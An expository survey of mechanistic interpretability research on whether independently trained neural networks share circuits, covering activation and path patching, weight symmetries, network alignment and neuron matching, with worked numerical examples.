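# Finding circuits shared by independently trained neural networks

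## Background: circuits, separate training runs and the claim that they agree

An artificial neural network computes its output through a long series of simple operations controlled by numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the network does its task well. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Repeating the same procedure with a new seed produces different weights, but usually about the same level of performance. Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers while their weights look unrelated, which leaves open whether they compute those answers in the same way.

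In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that train a language model of the same design on the same data would end up with the same internal components. They trained up to 50 copies of each of several small designs, changing only the seed between copies of the same design. Components in the first and last layers had close counterparts in other copies, while those in the middle layers were harder to match.

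Two networks are independently trained if they start from different random weights and no weights are copied from one to the other. They may have the same or different architectures (the layout of their parts) and training data. A fine-tuned copy of an existing model does not qualify, because it starts with that model's circuits already in place.

### Neurons, attention heads and the residual stream

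A neuron, the smallest part of a network, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier layers as input. Early work on circuits concerned image classifiers of this kind. Most recent work concerns transformers, the architecture used in today's language models.

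A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving aside a normalisation step:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

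Here h(0) is the token's starting vector. Attn is the output of a layer's attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the tokens up to that point, then adds a transformed weighted sum of their vectors to the stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the output of a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Because these outputs are summed, a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and see how this affects the model's answer.

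The numbering of heads and neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one network is no more likely to resemble head 3 in another than to resemble head 7. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, suggests looking instead for regularities in a mechanism's depth and in its relations to other mechanisms. Swapping two neurons together with their weights doesn't change the network's function. Because of this and other symmetries, the weights of two networks can't be compared one by one.

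Single neurons are also awkward units because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is usually a direction in the space of activations, that is, a weighted combination of neurons, whose strength tracks some property of the input.

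### What a circuit is and how researchers find one

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and the connections between them that causes a particular behaviour. One small, well-understood circuit continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. Barez and colleagues describe how a two-layer transformer does this. An attention head in the first layer copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C also holds the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer (an "induction head") uses that information to find C and raise its score. The second head depends on the first, so the circuit has to include both heads and the connection between them.

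Vision networks have circuits too. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced neurons that detect curves at a particular angle back to simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. The weights between two detectors are positive along the line of the curve if their orientations are similar, and negative if their orientations are opposite.

To show that a part belongs to a circuit, researchers intervene on it. The crudest intervention is ablation: remove the part, or replace its activation with a neutral value such as zero or its average, and see how far performance falls. Activation patching is more selective. It needs two prompts that differ in one relevant respect. Suppose the clean prompt is "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and the corrupted prompt has other names in it. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs the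 clean prompt again with one component's activation taken from the corrupted run. With M as a measure of performance, for example the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, the component's effect is

M(clean run) − M(clean run with the component replaced)

A large difference means the answer depended on information the component carried. Path patching applies the same replacement to a single connection, or edge, and leaves the rest of the network alone. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how researchers used path patching to trace a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses for sentences like the one about Mary.

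Every such test costs another run of the network, and a network has a great many edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores an edge with activation e as the size of

(e on the corrupted prompt − e on the clean prompt) · ∂M/∂e

The first factor is how much patching would change the activation. The second, the gradient, is how sensitive the performance measure is to small changes in that activation. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all edges at once. The researcher averages each edge's score over many prompt pairs and keeps the top k edges as the circuit.

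Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand. On two of them, it recovered the known circuit better than an earlier automated method that patches edges one after another. However, on a small model that completes Python documentation, its scores for individual edges correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and overstated those effects by a factor of about two. The method also fails when the gradient is zero, which rules out some performance measures. Later variants average the gradient over intermediate points between the two prompts to reduce the error. The researcher still chooses k, and so partly decides the size of the circuit.

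A proposed circuit has to pass two tests. The behaviour should survive when everything outside the circuit receives corrupted activations (sufficiency), and it should disappear when the circuit is removed (necessity). Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioural variance. Comparing circuits in two networks therefore means comparing two approximations.

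### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Attention heads and whole blocks of neurons are coarse units, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides finer units. It is a small extra network that reconstructs an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input, which makes each one more likely to represent something recognisable.

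An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, whereas a transcoder approximates the computation that a layer, usually an MLP block, performs. It takes the layer's input and predicts the output using a few active features, so it can replace the layer. Researchers can then trace how features in one layer affect features in the next and draw a circuit whose nodes are features.

The stand-in is imperfect. In one test that Barez and colleagues describe, replacing every MLP block of an 18-layer model with transcoders left the model's top prediction unchanged on only about half of the prompts. SAEs and transcoders are also trained, and Bali and colleagues caution that they do not settle on one canonical set of concepts, even when they reconstruct the activations well. A difference between two networks' dictionaries may therefore not reflect a difference between the networks themselves.

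### The universality hypothesis

In 2020 Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, which they called deliberately speculative. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." As evidence, they reported curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). The same four networks contained a less obvious detector for places where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

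Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They said a proper test would characterise several features and show that the same features recur in many networks. For circuits, it would also have to show the same pattern of weights between those features each time. Li and colleagues had already reported in 2015 that separately trained networks contain correlated neurons, but correlated neurons can detect different features. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, will respond to many of the same images. The 2020 evidence mostly concerned features rather than circuits, and simple features in early layers, where the images put tighter limits on what a network can learn.

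Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished a weak form of the universality hypothesis from a strong one after studying networks small enough to analyze completely. The networks learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, as in addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. All of them used the same general method, which turns each element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and a network can use rotations of several different frequencies. Which matrices a network used, how many, and in what order it learned them varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues took the shared method as good evidence for the weak form and the variation as evidence against the strong one.

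Definitions of strong and weak universality vary. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, stay close to Chughtai and colleagues, distinguishing networks that all share the same core features and circuits from networks that only reach analogous solutions by following common principles. Barez and colleagues separate algorithms from representations and treat strong universality as a claim about how networks encode information. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts two networks as having the same features if some rotation of one network's activation space aligns them with the other's. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of two models that process computer code, does not use a single scale from weak to strong. It found that both models had circuitry for the same concepts, but that the layers handling those concepts and the way the circuits build up over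 depth differed. Comparing only two models does not show whether the differences come from the seed, the data or the architecture.

From here on, strong universality means that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits, up to a relabelling of their parts. Weak universality means that they share an algorithm or a small family of mechanisms, while the details vary from run to run. The same result can count for or against universality depending on the definition, as has already happened with clock addition. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same addition data had learned quite separate circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) replies that the activations in question have equivalent geometry and topology, but claims only that this restores the possibility of universality.

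### What depends on the answer

If strong universality held, an explanation worked out in one network would apply to others, and Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could fill in once. If it were mostly false, they thought, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. Much of the field studies toy networks because they are easy to analyze, but Chughtai and colleagues argue that this helps explain large models only to the extent that the findings transfer. Otherwise, they argue, researchers should focus on automated tools that work on the large models directly.

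Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, hold that without universality the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network could have its own procedure for the same task. This seems too strong. Patching can establish a circuit in one network even if other networks do not share it, and Olah and colleagues themselves said that the failure of universality would not be fatal to research on circuits. Researchers would, however, lose the ability to reuse findings from one network in another. Under weak universality they would keep some of that ability, because they would know what kind of mechanism to look for, but they would still have to check each network.

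Assuming that a circuit found in one network also exists in others can mislead. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models used a few attention heads, arranged in much the same way at every size. In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components, so an explanation taken from a Qwen model would have been wrong for them, although they perform the same task. Bali and colleagues raise a related worry about scientific uses of neural networks. They warn that if a network trained on medical data contains a circuit that seems to explain a disease, the circuit may reflect the random seed and not the disease, and that the only way to find out is to retrain the network.

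### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers speak of "shared circuits" in three different situations, and only one of them bears directly on universality.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* starts from two vision models that both label the same picture a rabbit, and measures how much of their computation they share. It fits a single set of transcoder features to both models. A few hundred shared features per pair are enough to produce 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in each model. The comparison covers two networks at a time, and some of the agreement may come from fitting the same set of features to both.

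Other studies compare two tasks within one network. Lan and Barez, whose 2023 work Bereska and Gavves cite, found shared structure in the circuits a language model uses to continue different but related sequences. Such a result shows that a network reuses its parts, but it doesn't show whether a network trained from another seed would have the same parts. The 2020 wording of the hypothesis, "across models and tasks", covers both questions, which may be one reason people confuse them.

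Finally, one can run a circuit-finding method twice on the same network and the same task. Any difference between the resulting circuits then comes from the method or the choice of prompts. The difference can be substantial, according to earlier work that *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds a common core of edges in circuits that otherwise vary with the input. This variation affects every comparison between networks. Suppose two runs on one network give circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.5, meaning that half of the edges found in either circuit are in both. If circuits from two separately trained networks also score 0.5, the score is no evidence that the networks differ, because two runs on a single network differ just as much.

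## What makes two circuits the same

"The same circuit" has several meanings, so researchers can agree on every measurement of two networks and still disagree about whether the networks share a circuit. Trott (2025) raises this problem for attention heads in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott's criteria include what a head does, when it appears in training, its depth, and its relations to other heads.

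Whether two circuits count as the same depends on the criterion. Trott tracked heads that attend to the preceding token in nine seeds of each of four small Pythia language models. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their layer varied considerably more, so they look much more universal when compared by timing than by position.

For whole circuits, it helps to separate five senses of sameness, listed here from strict to loose:

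- Equal weights: once the symmetries have been undone, the two circuits have the same numbers as weights.
- Same parts: every neuron or head in one circuit has a single partner in the other that responds to the same inputs and has the same kind of effect on the parts it feeds.
- Same wiring: both circuits contain the same roles, connected in the same way, but a role may take one head in one network and three in the other.
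- Same information: a simple map, usually a linear one, turns the activations in a subspace of one network into those in a subspace of the other.
- Same algorithm: both networks go through the same steps, however they store the intermediate results.

Two circuits with equal weights are also the same in every other sense. Circuits with the same parts have the same wiring, and circuits with the same wiring run the same algorithm, at the level of detail used to describe the roles. The same wiring also means that both networks hold the same intermediate quantities, although the map between them may not be linear. Holding the same information does not guarantee running the same algorithm, or vice versa.

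### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

To say whether two sets of weights are equal, one first needs a list of the differences that don't matter.

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output if their weights and biases move with them. Let W₁ and b be the weights and biases going into the layer, W₂ the weights coming out, and P a matrix that reorders the neurons. The reordered network has PW₁ in place of W₁, Pb in place of b, and W₂Pᵀ in place of W₂. The heads of an attention layer can also swap places, because the layer adds up their outputs.

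Two circuits can also compute the same function when their ReLU neurons are scaled differently. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. This doesn't work for negative c, or for smooth functions such as GELU.

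Inside an attention head there is more freedom. The head gives each token a query vector q and a key vector k, and scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Rotating all queries and keys together preserves every dot product. More generally, any invertible matrix M will do, provided the queries get its inverse transpose:

(M⁻ᵀq) · (Mk) = q · k

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) proves that training can never determine the query and key matrices separately, because only their product affects the attention scores. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix M and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the scores unchanged. If queries and keys have D entries, M has D² free dimensions. Many language models also use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend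 on a token's position. M must then commute with those rotations. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), this leaves one rotation and one positive rescaling in each of D/2 planes, or D free dimensions. For a head with D = 64, RoPE reduces the free dimensions from 4,096 to 64.

The other half of the head determines what information to pass on, and RoPE does not restrict the changes of basis that leave its output the same. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the fact that (VR)(RᵀW_O) = VW_O for any rotation R, where V holds the value vectors and W_O the output weights.

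The last symmetry is a rotation of the whole residual stream. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides the stream's vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which does interfere with rotation, but one can fold the gains into the next weight matrix. One can then rotate the stream without changing the network's output, provided every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it applies the reverse. All the layers must use the same rotation because they share the stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, can be rewritten to allow the same rotation.

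The hidden layer of an MLP block has no such symmetry. Its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neighbouring weights can't fully compensate for a rotation. Pairing single neurons across networks can therefore make sense, but there is little reason to pair single coordinates of the residual stream.

Symmetries also matter for finding circuits. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant preserves the head's function but changes the size of the gradients with respect to those weights, and may change how heads rank by gradient. Edge attribution patching avoids this problem because it multiplies a change in activation by a gradient. If rescaling makes the change in activation four times larger, it makes the gradient four times smaller, so the product stays the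 same.

### A pair of networks that differ only by symmetries

Consider two networks with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first computes

y = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

Suppose one network has hidden neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), with output weights 2 and −1, and a second has hidden neurons ReLU(2·x₂) and ReLU(4·x₁), with output weights −0.5 and 0.5. Swapping the second network's neurons and rescaling their weights turns it into the first. Dividing the incoming weight of ReLU(4·x₁) by 4 and multiplying its output weight by 4 gives 2·ReLU(x₁). The same step with a factor of 2 turns −0.5·ReLU(2·x₂) into −ReLU(x₂).

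Each network has six weights, counting the zeros. The sum of squared differences between the two networks' weights is 30.5 at the start, 12.5 after the swap and 0 after the rescaling, so the networks have equal weights in the sense above, although their raw weights looked quite different.

Averaging the weights also shows this. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both networks output 2, but a network with the average of their raw weights outputs −0.125. Swapping the neurons before averaging gives an output of 3.125, and swapping and rescaling them gives 2.

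### Aligning the weights of trained networks

With large trained networks, nobody knows in advance which neurons to swap. Researchers search for an alignment and often judge it by averaging the networks. If θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and L is the loss (the error that training reduces), the barrier at a mixing proportion λ is

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

The reported barrier is the largest value of this quantity for λ between 0 and 1. A barrier near zero means every mixture works about as well as the two networks it combines.

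Theus and colleagues recount how Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that ordinary training always leads to the same low-loss region, once one allows for the order of the neurons. A year later Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding the reordering. One of them, weight matching, looks for the order that makes the two networks' weights overlap most. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the method handles one layer at a time while holding its neighbours fixed. Another version trained the alignment and reached a zero barrier on modified ResNets, a type of image classifier.

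Reordering was not enough for transformers, so Theus and colleagues used the wider set of symmetries. They matched heads by comparing the products of their query and key matrices, and of their value and output matrices, because the symmetries inside a head leave these products unchanged. They also fitted one rotation for the residual stream. In their "learned matching", they then adjusted the alignment to directly reduce the mixed network's task loss. They tested small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 images, and two small GPT-2-style language models on text from books.

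| Alignment | Barrier, vision transformers | Barrier, GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with the residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with the residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching barely changed the pairing of neurons and heads that weight matching had found. Most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between these networks came from their different coordinates.

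However, a zero barrier doesn't mean that the aligned weights are equal. Learned matching searches for mixtures that perform well, and two different sets of weights can have good mixtures. The language models, which were six-layer networks trained for the experiment, still had a barrier of 0.41 after matching.

### Sharing a circuit without equal weights

If two circuits have equal weights after alignment, each part of one has an exact counterpart in the other, and removing either has the same effect. Equal weights are therefore sufficient for a shared circuit, but not necessary.

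Two heads can have the same role but different weights, even when no symmetry relates them. If a head already gives almost all its attention to the preceding token, doubling its query weights makes the scores more extreme but hardly changes where it attends. This change is not a symmetry, because the key weights do not shrink to compensate. Comparisons of whole networks are also affected by unused parts, whose weights training does not push towards the same values in different seeds. In a small transformer that tracks nested brackets, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found two heads whose removal made almost no difference, though their weights were as large as those of some useful heads.

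The same experiment tested whether the weights of several seeds could be aligned using the symmetries listed above, but it allowed only rotations inside each head, not every invertible matrix. The largest mean squared error in any weight matrix remained between 0.26 and 0.30, against a target of 0.001 set in advance. This was the easier version of the test, since the later seeds used frozen copies of the first seed's input and output weights. Yet the networks behaved almost identically, and a single rotation brought their activations close together. A final refinement of the search had roughly halved the error, so a better search, or one with more freedom inside the heads, might reduce it further. But predictions from one seed about the effect of removing a component also matched poorly, correlating at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects in the others. The networks held much the same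 information, but the evidence that they had the same parts was weak.

Two circuits can also have the same wiring but different parts. A network may replace one neuron that contributes 2·ReLU(x) with two neurons that each contribute ReLU(x). The role and its connections are unchanged, but a rule that pairs neurons one to one leaves one neuron unmatched. Something like this seems to happen in larger models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier work on the circuit that picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. That work found that larger models used more components for what appeared to be the same procedure.

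### Two ways to compute an absolute value

The absolute value |x|, which drops a number's minus sign, shows how two networks can compute the same function through different circuits. One way is to add the positive and negative parts:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The other uses one hidden neuron and a direct path from the input to the output:

|x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x

For positive x the second formula gives 2x − x = x, and for negative x it gives 0 − x = −x. None of the symmetries above turns one network into the other, because reordering and rescaling hidden neurons can't create or remove a direct path.

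The two networks respond differently to ablation. If the neuron ReLU(x) is set to zero when x = 3, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −3. The networks have different parts and wiring, and if an algorithm includes its intermediate steps, they also use different algorithms.

The two networks hold the same information. Subtracting the first network's two hidden values gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which is the value the second network's direct path carries. So an invertible linear map converts one network's intermediate values into the other's. No rotation can do this, because rotations preserve angles, and the activations for positive and negative inputs point in directions 90 degrees apart in the first network and 135 degrees apart in the second. Whether the networks pass the same-information test therefore depends on which maps the researcher allows.

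The example also shows how little a zero barrier can prove. Give both networks two hidden neurons and a direct path, with weights of zero where a connection is unused, and move in a straight line from one to the other. At a fraction t of the way, the network computes

(1 + t)·ReLU(x) + (1 − t)·ReLU(−x) − t·x

which equals |x| for every t. The barrier is exactly zero, but the circuits at the two ends differ. This line exists only because the two neurons have exactly opposite input weights, whereas a symmetry in the list works for any weights.

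Addition on a clock face gives the reverse case, in which two networks share an algorithm but not the information they represent. One network might represent each hour as an angle of 30 degrees times the hour. To add 9 and 5, it adds 270 and 150 degrees and gets 420, the same as 60, which stands for 2. Another might use 150 degrees per hour, so 9 and 5 become 270 and 30 degrees, and their sum of 300 degrees also stands for 2. Both networks add angles, but across the twelve hours the sine and cosine of one network's angle are uncorrelated with those of the other's, so a linear map from one to the other explains none of the variance. Chughtai and colleagues found this kind of variation between seeds, with networks using the same general method but different frequencies.

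### Whether "same algorithm" is an empty claim

The loosest sense could make weak universality true by definition. Both absolute-value networks "take a number and return its size". If that counts as an algorithm, any two networks that give the same answers share an algorithm.

Sun and Toneva prove that the objection holds if nobody fixes the level of detail. Two models that give the same outputs on a task can both be validly described with only two variables, the input and the output, and these descriptions are identical. Even if the models' more detailed circuits differ, one can build a third model that runs both circuits side by side and averages their answers, and both circuits are correct simplified accounts of that model. And if each circuit contains at least one variable that does nothing, an unrestricted translation can encode the other circuit's whole state in that variable and so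 match the two perfectly. Sun and Toneva conclude that a comparison must fix which variables it describes and limit the translations it permits between circuits. A network then has no single true algorithm, because its algorithm depends on the level of detail chosen.

Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these, for example, then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. At the coarsest level of description, all six do the same thing. At the next level there are two methods, one that sorts and one that doesn't, and in full detail there are six. Saying that two networks both sort the list is informative because a network could solve the task without sorting.

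Fixing the level of detail may not be enough in practice. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for two XOR procedures in the network's neurons. To test each one, they copied an intermediate value from one input's run into another's and checked that the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements among the neurons. By this test, a second network that fitted either procedure would count as having "the same algorithm" as the first, even though the two procedures take different steps.

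As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of valid explanations, up to about four functions. Language models perform many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations in the same way, but Méloux and colleagues did not test this. Larger networks also offer more places to find a match.

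The objection therefore defeats only some claims of a shared algorithm. A useful claim identifies intermediate quantities, specifies in advance how a researcher may look for them, and would be false of some other network that does the task equally well. "Computes the absolute value" meets none of these conditions. "Adds the positive part to the negative part" meets all three, because it implies that removing the positive part when x = 3 gives an output of 0, whereas the network with the direct path outputs −3.

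## Matching neurons and attention heads

To test whether two networks have the same parts, a researcher has to decide which part of one to compare with which part of the other. The usual procedure is to run both networks on the same inputs, record the activation of every neuron, and correlate each neuron of network A with each neuron of network B. Let xₖ and yₖ be the activations of one neuron from each network on input k, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over all inputs. The correlation is

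r = Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √[Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)² · Σₖ (yₖ − ȳ)²]

A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its correlations, and the order of the neurons doesn't matter because the researcher compares all pairs. The researcher then uses the resulting table, which has a row for each neuron in A and a column for each neuron in B, to pair the neurons.

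### Greedy and one-to-one matching

Suppose each network has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Greedy matching gives each neuron in A its best partner in B, even if another neuron in A already has that partner. Here, A1 and A2 both get B1, A3 gets B2, and the average correlation is 0.8. One-to-one matching uses each neuron in B at most once and looks for the assignment with the highest total correlation. Here that assignment pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for an average of 0.6.

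Pairing neurons from the table in order of correlation, highest first, does not always find the best assignment. If the correlation between A1 and B2 were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the best assignment would pair A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, even though A1 still correlates most strongly with B1. Trying every assignment is infeasible for real networks, because two layers of 96 neurons can be matched in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

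The better method depends on the question. If A1 and A2 both detect vertical edges and network B has only one such detector, greedy matching correctly finds that everything A detects here has a counterpart in B. One-to-one matching has to pair A2 with an almost unrelated neuron, which makes sense only if the researcher wants to know whether both networks have the same parts in the same numbers. The result of greedy matching also depends on which network it starts from. The average is 0.63 when it starts from B, because B3 has no good partner in A, but this doesn't show up when it starts from A.

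Greedy scores are never lower than one-to-one scores on the same table of correlations. Each greedy score is the highest of many correlations, so it tends to be large even among unrelated neurons.

### Neurons in image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried both kinds of matching on four image classifiers. The networks had the same design, adapted from AlexNet, and learned from the same photographs, but started from different random weights. Their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Li and colleagues compared units only within the same layer. A unit here is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image.

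In the first layer, the best-matched filters were nearly identical, and for most of them greedy and one-to-one matching gave the same match. Deeper layers were harder to match. The share of units in one network with no match above 0.5 in another rose from 17 percent in the first layer to 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third and 92 percent in the fourth, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth. Repeating the early-layer matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relations, gave mostly the same pairs.

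A unit can lack a match because the other network never learned its feature, or because the other network spreads that feature over several units. Li and colleagues gave the example of a network that uses six filters for faces where another uses five. To distinguish the two cases, they trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from all the units in the same layer of another. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, so each prediction used only a few units.

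This worked reasonably well in the first two layers. In the first, about five units were enough to predict each unit in the other network, with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 for a map without the penalty. In the second, two or three units were enough, with an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. Predictions in the deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. Their fifth-layer map had a larger error without the penalty (0.484) than with a moderate one (0.436). The unpenalised map could have used the same weights as the penalised one, so the fitting probably went wrong, and the poor predictions are weak evidence that the deeper layers differ.

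Li and colleagues' last method grouped units from both networks by their correlations, and a group could contain more units from one network than from the other. One group had four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. The researchers concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the individual neurons that span them.

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) considered these methods too improvised and defined what it means for two groups of neurons to match. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so two groups can supply the same information if the same weighted sums can be formed from either. Each neuron is represented by a vector of its activations over all inputs. Group X in network A matches group Y in network B, with tolerance ε, if the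 distance from each vector in X to the subspace spanned by Y is at most ε times that vector's length, and vice versa.

For example, suppose that over two inputs, network A's neurons have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B's have (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first neuron in A matches the first in B. The second neurons don't match each other, but A's pair matches B's pair exactly, because (0, 1) is (1, 1) minus (1, 0). Wang and colleagues call a match "simple" if it is not a union of smaller matches, and both matches here are simple. Many small simple matches would mean that single neurons or small groups in one network have counterparts in the other. If all the simple matches are large, only large groups have counterparts.

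Two layers always have one largest match, which contains all the others. To find it, the researcher starts with every neuron in both layers, discards any that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce, and repeats until nothing changes. The share of neurons left is the similarity of the two layers.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each of several designs and found very low similarity in most convolutional layers, which apply filters across the image. In deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which the researchers attributed to both networks having the same images and correct answers. Even those layers had very few small simple matches. Two untrained networks also had some similarity, so a positive score doesn't require learning.

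Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different things or whether subspace matching was a poor measure. The measure is strict. If half the variance of every neuron comes from signals present in both networks and the other half from signals specific to its own network, every neuron is at least 0.7 of its length away from any linear combination of the other network's neurons. The similarity is then zero at any tolerance below 0.7, even though the networks share half their variance.

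Later work also suggests that the networks share more information than these scores indicate. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments from 2021 in which a linear map joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance. The 2018 result is still good evidence that neurons in these classifiers, singly or in small groups, rarely have close counterparts, but it is much weaker evidence that the networks compute different things.

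### Neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues applied greedy matching to language models and added a baseline. They used five seeds of GPT-2 small, five of GPT-2 medium, and models from the Pythia family. Keeping the design and data fixed made the models as likely as possible to agree. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and, for each MLP neuron in one model, found the most correlated neuron in each of the others, at any layer.

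GPT-2 medium has 98,304 such neurons, so the best of them will correlate to some extent with almost anything. To estimate by how much, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the second model by a square matrix of random numbers. This amounts roughly to a random rotation. Each new coordinate is a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer, so the layer keeps its information and its number of candidates, but no coordinate corresponds to a single neuron. They then searched the mixtures for the best match and subtracted its correlation from the original one:

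excess correlation = (best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the four other models, was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best partner correlates at 0.8 and whose best mixture correlates at 0.2 qualifies, because the difference is 0.6. It would not qualify if its best partner correlated at only 0.6.

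Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, just over 1 percent, qualified as universal. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so size can't be the whole explanation. They take the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

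The rotation baseline tests whether single neurons in the second model match better than mixtures of neurons do. A low excess correlation therefore doesn't mean that the second model lacks the information, which may be spread over many neurons. A high excess correlation can arise simply because both models have the same vocabulary, since two neurons that respond only to the same word will correlate strongly. The most common universal neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers. These neurons show that the models have individual neurons dedicated to the same inputs, but they provide little information about later computations.

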